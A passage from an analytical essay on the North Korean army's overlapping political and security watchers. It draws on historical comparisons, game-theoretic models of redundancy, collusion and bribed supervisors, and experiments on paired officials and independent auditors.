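| Promotion | By competence and results in battle | By loyalty, even against proven fighters | Party-life scores weigh heavily; Pak sold posts |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted | Yearly winter and summer cycles, but farming and building take time in some units |
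| Command | Officers in the field decide | Centralised and divided | Superiors approve a company's tasks a day ahead; political officers can delay or block some orders |
| Information | Flows up, down and sideways | Restricted in all directions | Flows up and down; neighbouring units rarely share it |

The most persuasive evidence in the Vietnamese comparison comes from within the southern army. South Vietnam's leaders treated its 1st Division differently from the rest, with practices closer to those of an army organised to fight, and in the major battles it performed virtually as well as North Vietnamese units. The division served the same government and came from the same society as southern units that fought badly, so neither ideology nor national culture can easily explain why it fought better. However, this is only one division, and the leaders may have given it more freedom because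 it was already good or because they trusted its officers.

In Iran, similarly, regular units that had trained with the Americans under the Shah showed better tactical skill in the early battles than the revolutionary volunteers, but the country's new leaders credited the volunteers.

Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that a ruler who faces a serious threat of a coup is likely to adopt practices that squander military power, while a ruler with less to fear from his generals can let them do their jobs well. Talmadge (2018), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, reports initial evidence for this argument and casts doubt on explanations based on the degree of political intervention.

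North Vietnam offers only limited support to defenders of commissars, because a political officer's work depends on whether his party trusts the generals. A party that trusts them can let him spend his time on morale and discipline, while one that expects treason will want him to check the generals' movements and hold up their promotions. The Kims built up the KPA's political channel after scares about generals, so its commissars probably do more of this policing than North Vietnam's did.

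One drawback of the system that we can partly measure is the time KPA soldiers spend on ideology. One of Hutchinson's witnesses said that a soldier gets 10,000 hours of political indoctrination in ten years. The usual schedule of two hours a day, five or six days a week, adds up to only 5,200 to 6,240 hours, so he may have been counting other meetings or quoting a slogan. A soldier who served in the 1980s described a day with two hours of indoctrination and at least five of training and target practice, so on paper ideology takes less time than training.

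The political side can also help the army learn. After a naval clash in the Yellow Sea in the early 2000s, soldiers received material about a glorious victory. A witness said the material for officers was about mistakes, including a slow headcount that delayed mobilisation and ships that sailed with too little fuel. This suggests that the army had not completely shut down the flow of information.

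### What the Soviets kept and what they gave up

Soviet policy on whether commissars should share command changed repeatedly, sometimes in wartime. In the civil war after 1917, a commander's orders needed his commissar's signature. During the 1920s the party began to let trusted commanders decide alone. Stalin restored dual command in 1937, as he purged the officer corps, and dropped it in August 1940 after the Winter War against Finland, which the Soviets won despite fighting very poorly. He brought it back in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and abolished it for good in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

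Stalin turned to commissars when the army was already in trouble or under suspicion, so the bad years and the commissars would have coincided even if the commissars had done no harm. By late 1942, when single command returned, the army also had more equipment and more experienced officers. It is therefore hard to tell how much the command system affected the army's results in battle.

When the Soviet high command took away the commissars' power to hold up orders, it kept political officers as deputies to the commanders and left the secret police in the units. It evidently thought it could drop the second signature and still know what its officers were doing. North Korea has kept some version of that power in its peacetime army. A delayed order does little harm in peacetime, but in war it could lead to the loss of a battalion.

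### Kursk

North Korean troops have fought in Russia's Kursk region since late 2024, in the KPA's first large ground combat since 1953. The fighting should test Byman and Lind's prediction that North Korea would fight poorly because it chooses commanders for loyalty, holds key units back to defend the regime and discourages commanders from communicating. But there are few reliable reports of what the political and security officers did there, so it is unclear whether they delayed orders or kept frightened soldiers obedient.

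Casualty figures can't fill this gap. Talmadge points out that high losses may come from bad leaders repeating a failed attack or from well-trained soldiers refusing to give up. Low losses may mean great skill or a quick surrender. The troops in Kursk were also an unusual sample because most reportedly came from special forces, and they fought beside Russian units with Russian support. Ordinary KPA infantry would not have that help in a war in Korea.

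To judge the channels, we would need to know who could halt an attack, how long approval took, and whether reports of failure reached a general who could act on them. We might eventually learn some of this from captured orders and interviews with prisoners.

### Neighbours who may not talk

Hutchinson's witnesses agreed that KPA units share information with each other only for some training and tactical purposes. Artillery and infantry may talk while they practise taking a hill, and front-line units may ask each other for supporting fire. Otherwise, information passes only between superiors and subordinates. One witness saw no reason for the commanders of two battalions in the same regiment to discuss anything, since both would have received the same information.

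They would have a reason as soon as something unexpected happened. Suppose an enemy column slips between two neighbouring battalions that belong to different divisions. The battalion that sees it reports to its regiment, which tells the division, which tells the corps. The warning then goes down through the other division and regiment to the neighbouring battalion. If each of these six transmissions takes ten minutes, the neighbour gets the warning after an hour, when it may already have met the column.

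The communications equipment doesn't help. A witness who served until 1989 said only one officer in a battalion could decode urgent Morse messages. A more recent witness from the air force described video calls and email, but these too ran between a division and the regiments below it.

The same rule may make a coup harder. A colonel who wants to move on the capital needs at least a few neighbours to join him or stay in barracks, and he has no innocent reason to call them. When officers almost never talk to each other, a call between two colonels is suspicious in itself, as it would not be if they talked all day. The restriction could therefore help security officers detect plots without adding any watchers.

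The evidence that restricting communication between units prevents coups is weaker than the evidence that it loses battles. Talmadge counts the restriction among the practices that make armies fight badly. De Bruin found that barriers to coordination were not the main reason coups fail in countries that counterbalance the army with other armed forces. She studied coordination between separate forces, not between regiments of one army, so the barriers could still matter within the KPA. But KPA officers also meet legitimately, at staff exercises and at the political university in Pyongyang, where a careful plotter could approach others gradually.

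The rule could also be dangerous if the regime broke down. Hutchinson worries that units cut off from the leader might carry out their pre-assigned tasks, including attacks on South Korea, without knowing what was happening around them.

A ruler can adopt these measures separately. Political officers, security officers and inspectors could all do their work in an army whose battalions were free to talk to each other, and a ruler who replaced them with one auditor could still ban such contact. The ban comes from the fear of coups, so it would be unfair to attribute all of its harm to the overlapping channels.

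### Why no coup has succeeded

The regime's survival is weak evidence that the channels prevent coups. Suppose, for illustration, that without them North Korea would have had a 1% chance of a successful coup each year. It would then have had about a 46% chance of getting from 1948 to 2026 without one. If the channels halved the yearly risk, that chance would be about 68%. The absence of a successful coup is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the channels halve the risk as if they do nothing.

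In a poor country with a huge army, the risk without the channels may be far higher than 1%. But the other tools that Byman and Lind describe could have brought it down to 1% without political officers.

Rewards are the most obvious of these tools. Byman and Lind estimate that the Kims depend on between 200 and 5,000 people, whom they keep happy with housing, imported luxuries and jobs in trading companies that earn foreign currency. The army as a whole also gets prestige from its nuclear weapons.

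Kinship and old school ties come next. Graduates of the Mangyongdae Revolutionary School alone made up 32% of the Central Committee's military commission, according to a figure that Byman and Lind cite. The regime also punishes families, so a plotter risks his parents, children and cousins as well as himself, which may deter even a man who is ready to die.

Corruption may be one of these tools. Byman and Lind note that rulers try to make their security services complicit in corruption and repression, because officers who have profited from a regime can't easily change sides when a rival appears. If the Kims think this way, a commissar who sells promotions modestly helps the regime even though the auditors have failed to stop him, at least until he builds his own following.

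Others think ideology matters most. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers, periodicals and leaders' writings, concludes that the main lesson Pyongyang drew from the Soviet collapse was to strengthen indoctrination. The party published these texts about itself, so it probably emphasised ideology in them more than bribes and informers. But if ideology does keep soldiers loyal, part of the GPB's contribution comes from its teaching and would remain even if it never reported anyone.

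*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) traces the long survival of some autocracies to their origins in violent revolutions, which destroy rival centres of power and leave behind a party and an army that grew up together. North Korea fits this pattern only partly, because Soviet occupation put Kim Il Sung in power. But he did overturn the old social order, and he filled the top posts with men who had fought beside him as guerrillas.

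*Why North Korea Survives* (Greitens 2024) calls the keys to the regime's survival "multifold". The Kims have used nearly all of these tools at once for decades, and there is no period in which they used only the overlapping chains or only the other tools. We therefore can't separate the effects by studying North Korea alone.

The tools also depend on each other. An officer fears an informer's report because of what will happen to his family, and he fears for his family only if somebody is likely to report him. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much each tool contributes separately to the regime's survival.

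Byman and Lind raise a further objection to their own argument. Only strong regimes can run informers, camps and rival agencies, so these tools may be signs of strength as well as causes of it. They think the tools help, since informers plainly make it harder for opponents to organise. That seems right, but the support for it comes from how informers work, and the number of years without a coup adds little.

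## Formal models of when another watcher helps

The best support for informers may come from how they work, so this section sets out how they are supposed to. A formal model starts from a few assumptions about what watchers see and want, and derives what they will do. It can show which facts about a security officer matter most, but not how many bribes a real one takes. The numbers below keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for the KPA.

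### How much shared failure cancels the advantage of numbers

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies make a government more reliable, though reformers tended to regard them as waste. Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. One of his examples, quoted by the blog Farnam Street, is a car with two braking circuits, either of which can stop it.

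Suppose a regiment has three independent channels and each catches half of all offences, so that together they catch 87.5%. If the same money would buy one auditor who catches 80%, the ruler would still do better with the three channels, even though each is much weaker than the auditor.

Now let the channels fail together some of the time. In a share c of cases they act as one, perhaps because they all get their news from the same sergeant or fear the same general. In those cases they catch 50% between them, and in the rest they catch 87.5%. Overall detection is then:

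0.875 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c = 0.875 − 0.375c

The single auditor does better once c, the share of cases in which the watchers act as one, exceeds 0.2. At that point, those cases account for half of everything the watchers miss. Adding a fourth channel raises the break-even point only to about 0.31, and above 0.4 the auditor outperforms any number of channels.

People who design parts to fail independently can still miss a single cause that makes them all fail. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, and engineers thought losing all four was practically impossible until volcanic ash stopped all four on a British Airways flight near Jakarta in 1982.

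Software engineers face the same choice between several versions of a program and one very good one. *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* concludes that diverse, independent channels running in parallel are significantly better, especially where failure is costly. A software company can keep its channels independent by separating its teams and giving them different tools, but the KPA moves officers between the GPB and the MSC, and the OGD relies on the GPB's reports. So c is probably well above zero, and Pak Hui Chol's long run looks like a common-cause failure, but outsiders cannot measure c.

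Landau also argued that overlap exposes errors, a benefit that does not depend on the watchers catching more. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) applies his ideas to American weapons buying. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and had no good way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, a ruler whose only auditor reports 40 thefts has no good way of knowing whether there were 50 or 400.

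With two independent watchers, the ruler can estimate the total number of offences the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Say the security officer and the commissar each report 50 offences, and 25 appear on both lists. The commissar has found half of the offences the security officer reported, so he probably finds about half of all offences, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists contain 75 different offences, so about 25 went unreported.

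This estimate is far too low if the watchers share a blind spot or copy from each other, because their lists then overlap more. With 40 offences in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 63. The watchers have reported 60 between them, so the ruler would conclude that they had missed almost nothing. If they colluded on what to report, they would appear to have missed even less.

### Acting on one report or waiting for two

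As before, we assume that each watcher wrongly accuses 5% of innocent units in a year, and that the auditor does too. For the last column of the table, we also assume that 20 units in 1,000 are hiding an offence.

| Rule | Guilty units caught | Innocent units accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single auditor | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Three watchers, any one report is enough | 87.5% | 14.3% | 11% |
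| Three watchers, two must agree | 50% | 0.7% | 58% |
| Any one report brings in the auditor, who decides | 70% | 0.7% | 67% |

If one watcher's report is enough for an accusation, about eight out of nine accusations are false. If two watchers must agree, the three together catch no more than a single watcher would. A ruler afraid of a coup may reasonably act on any single report, but that rule makes little sense for stolen rice.

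In the last row the ruler uses both the watchers and the auditor. The watchers only raise suspicions, and the auditor visits about 157 units instead of 1,000. This arrangement has the same low rate of false alarms as the two-report rule and catches 70% of offenders instead of 50%. It costs more than either the watchers or the auditor alone, and it works only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the watchers'. If he begins by reading the commissar's file, he will tend to repeat the commissar's mistakes.

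Agreement between watchers is also weaker evidence when they share sources. If the three behave as a single watcher in a fifth of cases, the false alarm rate under the two-report rule roughly doubles, to 1.6%, because one rumour can reach the ruler through two of them.

### When each watcher leaves it to the others

The calculations so far assume that watchers work just as hard when there are others to back them up. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned after the attacks of September 2001 that posting more guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. The guards may all fail from one cause, they may leave the work to each other, and people who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic guarded site and found support for two of the three, including failure from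 a common cause.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy took the agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, agents decide how much effort to make, and their goals may differ from those of their "principal" (the person who hires them, here the ruler). *Redundancy and Reliability* likewise shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because people free-ride.

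The volunteer's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows how this happens. Suppose every watcher knows about a theft. Each gains 4 if anyone reports it, because an unreported theft would eventually hurt them all. A watcher who reports it loses 1 in trouble and ill will, while the others lose nothing.

A lone watcher always reports, because reporting gives him a payoff of 3 and silence gives him nothing. With two watchers, each would prefer the other to report. A watcher who reports still gets 3, while one who stays silent gets 4 if his colleague reports and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when the colleague reports three times out of four. If both report at that rate, neither can gain by changing, and both stay silent in 1 case out of 16. With three watchers, by the same reasoning, each reports half the time, and all three stay silent in 1 case out of 8.

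But a watcher seldom knows what his colleagues have seen. If each notices only half of all offences and can't tell whether the others noticed, he has less reason to count on them. Combining the two models gives these chances that somebody reports an offence:

| Number of watchers | Everyone notices every offence | Each notices half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
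| 4 | 84% | 84% |

In the right-hand column, up to three watchers report everything they notice, though with three the decision to report is a close one. A fourth lowers detection, because each man then has enough colleagues to make keeping quiet worth the risk. The best number would change with different costs, but a model like this always has a point after which another watcher lowers detection.

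An easy fix is for everyone to know that the security officer does the reporting. He then always reports, and the others can stay silent without any loss. This is an argument for a single auditor, who can't assume that somebody else will report. The KPA gets part of this benefit by dividing up the work, as the two security officers in the border company did with their platoons.

The model assumes that every watcher gains when any one of them reports. In the KPA, a report can hurt them all, because superiors punish the watchers along with the commander. This makes reporting less likely than the model predicts, and if the expected punishment outweighs the gain, even a lone watcher keeps quiet.

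### The race to report

A ruler can end the waiting by rewarding the man who reports. In the example above, any private reward greater than 1 makes reporting worthwhile for every watcher, whatever he expects the others to do. Punishing silence also works. If a watcher would lose more than 1 for keeping quiet about something a colleague reported, he is better off reporting it too.

Extra watchers can lead to more false reports when they are unsure whether anyone is guilty. Suppose a watcher gains 1 point for a correct report, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 8 for staying silent about a real offence that a colleague reports. With no colleagues, he reports when he thinks guilt more likely than not. With one colleague who catches half of all offences, he reports when he thinks the chance of guilt is above 1 in 6. With a second such colleague, the threshold falls to 1 in 8. It falls only because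 he is protecting himself against his colleagues, and most of his reports on such weak suspicions will be wrong.

The ruler would have to raise the penalty for a wrong accusation from 1 to 7 to bring him back to even odds. Security services that treat a careless remark as a plot seem unlikely to punish wrong accusations that heavily. The KPA therefore probably has both problems. Its watchers rush to report talk, because being found to have ignored it is dangerous and reporting it carries little risk, but they keep quiet about thefts they profit from.

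### The price of silence

Economists began to model bribed supervisors in the 1980s. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, a supervisor watches an agent for a principal and can take the agent's money to misreport what he has seen. Kofman and Lawarree's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) added a distinction between internal auditors, who cost nothing but can be bribed, and external auditors, who are expensive but assumed to be honest. That assumption did not hold for the GPB's visiting investigators, who took bribes although they came from outside the unit.

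Having three watchers instead of one does not by itself make them more expensive to bribe. Suppose a commander's thefts earn him 12 a month, and each of three watchers is promised 5 for reporting him. He has to offer each of them more than 5, or over 15 in all, so theft no longer pays. But a single auditor promised 15 would cost just as much to bribe.

But paying the lone auditor that much creates two new problems. The ruler owes him 15 every time he does his job. And since 15 is more than the commander's 12, the two men could stage a theft, report it and share the difference.

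Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, found a way around both with a second watcher. Both watchers see the truth and report at the same time. The ruler pays nothing extra when their reports agree. When they disagree, the one who can prove his report gets a reward and the other is punished. The commander won't spend more on bribes than he steals, so if he pays both equally, each gets at most 6. With a reward and a punishment of 7, a watcher's result depends on his colleague like this:

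| | His colleague reports the theft | His colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| He reports the theft | 0 | 7 |
| He takes the bribe and stays silent | −1 | 6 |

Each man does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report, although each would have had 6 if both had kept quiet. In general, this requires only that the reward and the punishment each exceed half of what the commander stands to gain. Since both watchers tell the truth, the ruler never has to pay the reward. A lone auditor can't give him this at any salary, because the auditor has no colleague who might contradict him.

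The scheme's assumptions suit a tax office better than a North Korean regiment. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that a watcher can falsify evidence only with the agent's cooperation, which rules out framing an innocent man. Where police beat confessions out of people, a watcher may be lying even when he has evidence for his report.

They also assume that a commander who is reported loses only what he stole. This matters because, as their 1993 article explains, a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If our commander would pay 88 to escape a firing squad, on top of the 12 he hopes to keep, he can offer the two watchers 50 each, and the reward for honesty has to rise accordingly. His offer is limited only by what he owns or can borrow. Executions may deter some officers from stealing, but when others steal anyway, the threat of execution makes their watchers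 harder to keep honest.

A commander can also pay a watcher not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from paying him to lie. A watcher who never opened the fuel store hasn't falsified anything, so a colleague's honest report makes him look lazy rather than corrupt. They find that the principal can ignore the problem where looking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. That roughly describes the situation of a political officer who lives among the soldiers, but probably not that of someone who would have to work through a trading company's accounts.

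A commander can also use threats instead of bribes to silence a watcher. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) consider an agent, similar to a commander, who threatens to retaliate against the only person able to inform on him. If the principal, here the ruler, intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer who reported him. Having three watchers gives them some protection because the commander can't be sure which one informed. But he could still threaten all three, and a ruler could give a lone auditor much of the same protection by also inspecting some units at random.

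### Why long service together undoes the dilemma

Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge in a footnote that collusion becomes more likely when the game is repeated, and that the principal must keep the supervisors from communicating. They think this is reasonable for a government with a very large pool of supervisors. The KPA has such a pool, but it posts political and security officers to the same regiments, where they meet every day.

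Repeated dealings greatly raise the reward needed to make a watcher report the commander. Suppose the commander pays each watcher 6 every month, and a watcher who reports him collects 7 once and never gets another bribe. If the arrangement has a 90% chance each month of surviving into the next, the bribes are worth 60 in expectation (6 divided by 0.1), so no watcher would give them up for 7. A reward of 7 works only if the chance of survival is below one in seven. Even a reward of 12, a whole month's theft, works only if that chance is below one half.

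The punishment no longer affects the calculation, because a watcher is punished only if a colleague has reported, and nobody reports as long as the bargain holds.

In this model, moving border guards every three years should have achieved almost nothing. If a guard has one chance in 36 of leaving in any month, bribes of 6 a month are worth 216 to him. Yet the smuggler in Hutchinson's account found business harder after the moves began. The model leaves out the time it takes to learn which guards are safe to approach, and perhaps rotation works mainly by making smugglers learn this again.

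A promotion is a better reward than money because its benefits last for years. But this only works if honest officers get promoted. Where posts are for sale, bribe money pays for promotions.

Shared guilt has a similar effect to repeated bribes. If the commissar knows about the security officer's smuggling, and the security officer knows about the commissar's illegal dealings in diesel, either can answer a report with one of his own, so both have a reason to stay silent. American competition authorities deal with this problem among price-fixing companies by granting immunity to the first one that confesses. The same rule would give each of two guilty watchers a reason to confess first, but a regime that shoots the whole group can't offer that incentive.

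### Inspectors who may or may not know that they are second

Two full-time inspectors are expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the ruler could send the second one only sometimes. A severe punishment isn't enough to make this work. Suppose the theft is again worth 12, the reward is 10, and the ruler sends a second inspector in half of the cases where the first has found nothing. If neither inspector knows whether he is first or second, any bribe between about 3.4 and 8 can buy both of them, however severe the punishment, because each expects the other to accept and so doesn't expect to be caught.

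If the second inspector always knows he is second, collusion is still possible in another form. He knows that the first inspector lied, and he could earn 10 by reporting the lie, so the commander gives him 10 and the first inspector up to 2.

Their solution is to tell the second inspector his position some of the time, without ever letting the commander know when. Suppose the ruler tells him on half of his visits and sets the punishment at 27. An inspector who knows he is second wants at least 10, which a commander who has already paid the first inspector can't afford. The first inspector now runs a one-in-four risk of exposure and won't accept less than 7.4, but the most the commander can profitably offer is 7.2. The bargain therefore fails, though it would have survived with a punishment of 25.

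von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, generalise the idea. They show that a principal can remove collusion altogether with rules that give the colluding parties private information they didn't start with. Each then has to wonder what the other knows before agreeing to a price.

Inspections in the KPA look more like the case in which the second man always knows he is second. The political and security officers live in the unit, and whoever comes from headquarters knows that they were there first and reported nothing. In the model, the last person to look gets the large bribe. The witness who managed a division's stores described visitors collecting money. This fits the model, but greedy superiors would explain it just as well.

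Another approach is to divide information among the watchers so that each has less to sell. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting the monitoring of a firm among several self-interested regulators can make collusion easier to prevent. In an earlier version, summarised by Kofman and Lawarrée, the reason is that information brings increasing returns to a corrupt watcher. For example, a watcher who controls both the fuel log and the depot's stock count can hide a theft completely, but if he controls only the log, he leaves a mismatch that others can find, so his silence is worth much less than half as much.

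The 1999 result assumes that in bargaining the regulators make the offers and the firm accepts them, whatever it has to hide. In the KPA, either side might make the offer. Still, the GPB's Organization Bureau, which combines so many tasks in one office, is close to the opposite of the arrangement that works best in the model.

### Testing the watcher

Adding a second watcher to check the first raises the question of who checks the second. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) offers a way to avoid adding watchers without end. For example, a restaurant owner hires a man to count the till every night and report any shortage. Paying him for finding shortages makes him invent them, paying him for a correct till makes him hide them, and a flat wage lets him skip the counting. So the owner sometimes secretly takes money out herself. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a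 shortage, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

In our transport company, the ruler secretly orders the commander to leave the store a few barrels short in one month out of ten. The security officer earns 10 if he reports the shortage in a test month, and 1.11 if he reports full tanks in an ordinary one. If he checks the tanks and tells the truth, he averages 2 a month, minus an assumed 1 for the effort of checking. If he doesn't check, he averages 1 whatever he writes. He therefore does equally well either way, and slightly higher pay is enough to make him check. Because he can't distinguish a planted shortage from a real theft, he reports both.

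Rarer tests require larger payments. With one test in a hundred months, the officer would have to earn 100 for catching it, so any limit on what the ruler can pay also limits how rare the tests can be. Rahman points out that American organisations run similar tests. Airport security projects images of bombs onto X-ray screens, and some police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who handed them in.

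A ruler could test for bribery in the same way. Suppose one bribe offer in four is a trap that the ruler has arranged with the commander. An officer keeps 6 from each genuine bribe, so accepting every offer gains him an average of 4.5 per offer before any punishment. Refusing is the better choice if the punishment for accepting a trap bribe is above 18. This test works on a single auditor as well as on several watchers, so it narrows the advantage that the second watcher had in the prisoner's dilemma.

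Rahman acknowledges that the commander can undermine the method by telling the security officer which months are tests, since the officer can then collect his pay without looking at a single tank. Rahman describes payments that remove the commander's reason to reveal this for free, but they can't prevent the officer from buying the information. He says that adding one more worker to the group makes a contract that withstands collusion possible. The method also requires the ruler to make the promised payments and someone to deliver the secret orders. In the KPA, those orders would most likely pass through the GPB, whose own officers are among the people who most need testing.

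## Experiments with two inspectors, paired officials and outside auditors

In the models, watchers report or keep quiet depending on which benefits them more. Experimenters have put people in similar positions, with real money at stake, and measured how often they lied or took bribes. The results are more relevant to fuel theft and the sale of posts than to coups.

A ruler who distrusts an inspector can add a second one or change who appoints and pays the first. Reformers often do both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Suppose a factory hires its own pollution auditor, who underreports its pollution. A second auditor hired by the factory would also depend on it for next year's work, whereas a single auditor chosen and paid by the government would have less reason to underreport.

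### Two officials who must agree

Under the "four-eyes principle", an official can act only with a colleague's consent. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, calls it one of the most prominent recommendations against corruption but says that neither theory nor evidence supported it. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, uses it as one of six examples in discussing standard practices that critics find costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

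Schikora tested the principle at the University of Munich with 192 participants. In his game, a briber can offer an official up to 12 units of money. An official who accepts receives three times the amount offered. He can then keep the money and do nothing, or do the briber a favour that costs him 4 units, earns the briber 16 and costs the public 24. Participants stayed in the same small groups for ten rounds.

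In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. If their choices differed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The deal failed if they did not then agree, so either official could block it.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who had to split it. If two officials had each agreed to 25% of deals independently, only about 6% would have gone through.

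Schikora attributes this to two people being better than one at working out what earns the most in the long run. A briber who gets his favour has a reason to pay again in the next round, and pairs acted on this more consistently, especially when the bribe was large. Bribers also sent more when the officials would split the money, about 4.2 units on average instead of 3.2.

The results are weaker evidence about honesty than they seem, because a deal with a lone official counted as failed whether the official refused the bribe or took it and did nothing. Part of the gap may therefore come from lone officials who cheated the briber. The public still lost more money when pairs decided.

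These pairs resemble a commander and the political officer who co-signs his orders, so the experiment is evidence against relying on a second signature. It doesn't test the effect of having two officers report separately, because neither official could inform on the other and nobody above them was waiting for a report.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on letting the officials talk. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant effect. In a similar game, requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference when people played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly.

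### People who profit together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw the report, rolled another die and reported a second number. In the main version, both players earned money only if the two numbers matched, and higher matches paid more. Nobody could check the dice, so either player could lie without risk.

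The experimenters then varied B's pay and kept A's the same. They ran 20 pairs in each version, and 36 people each played both parts alone.

| Version | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.3 |
| Pair; B gets €1 whatever happens | 8.3 |
| One person plays both parts | 11.0 |
| Pair; B gets €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| Pair; B gets €6 for any match | 15.3 |
| Pair; each gets the matching number in euros | 16.3 |

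Adding a second person who shared the profit increased the lying. When B received fixed pay instead, pairs reported roughly half as many matches. This is the clearest laboratory evidence here that what a checker stands to gain can matter more than whether there is a checker at all. But fixed pay did not make B honest, since pairs still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would.

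Changing A's pay in the same ways had almost the same effect, although only B could make the numbers match. B was evidently responding to what A would gain. In the main version, five A players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 B players did so. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people take a partner's blatant lying as an invitation to lie too. They got similar results with another 236 people in Britain, where doubling the payments did not change how much people lied.

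A KPA commander also needs his report to match those of the political officer and the security officer. The dice game suggests that matching reports are weak evidence of the truth unless somebody can expose a shared lie.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plants choose and pay their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, costs roughly 40,000.

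In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how about half of 473 plants were audited in 2009 and 2010. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

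The engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings at these plants were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The old rules already barred an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, the same interval at which the KPA moved its border guards. In Gujarat, at least, this rule did not keep the auditors honest.

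Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation report on the same project, gives average particle levels of under 200 parts per million in the reformed group and over 250 in the other, against a limit of 150.

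Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors.

Reducing the auditors' dependence may explain this result, but the reform also added a checker, since college engineers inspected the same chimneys and drains as the auditors. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the parts, though the timing hints that pay mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect the auditors' income. Random assignment, central payment and repeat readings had already been in place for a year.

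The parts probably depend on each other. Without the engineers, nobody would have known which auditors deserved the bonus, and a factory could still have paid its assigned auditor on the side. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, the engineers alone would have had less effect, because auditors known for leniency would still have attracted customers.

### More visits from the same regulator

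Another part of the Gujarat project came closer to adding inspectors without changing whom they depended on. Recently retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to a randomly chosen half of 961 plants. These plants averaged 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

Plants that received extra visits were cited for violations more than twice as often, but the regulator hardly increased the penalties that cost them money, such as cutting off their electricity. In the preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) concluded that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly.

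The preliminary estimate is too imprecise to show that independence works and more visits don't, because its margin of error includes a reduction as large as the one from the audit reform. The visits also went to plants at random, and the 2018 paper attributes their weak effect to this poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it went to half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

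That supports using the watchers' reports to decide where to send an auditor. But whoever chooses the targets can protect his friends. If Pak Hui Chol had any say in where the GPB's inspectors went, he could have kept them away from officers who had paid him. A ruler would probably want some random visits as well, even if auditors find less on each one.

The lack of penalties also matters. Another inspector can give the authorities more information, but a plant that expects only a warning letter has little reason to clean up. Similarly, another security officer in a regiment would achieve little if his headquarters filed his reports without acting on them.

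### Villagers and government auditors

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The projects were in 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. Olken measured theft by comparing each project's official cost with an estimate by independent engineers.

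Government auditors normally checked 4% of projects. Raising this to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending.

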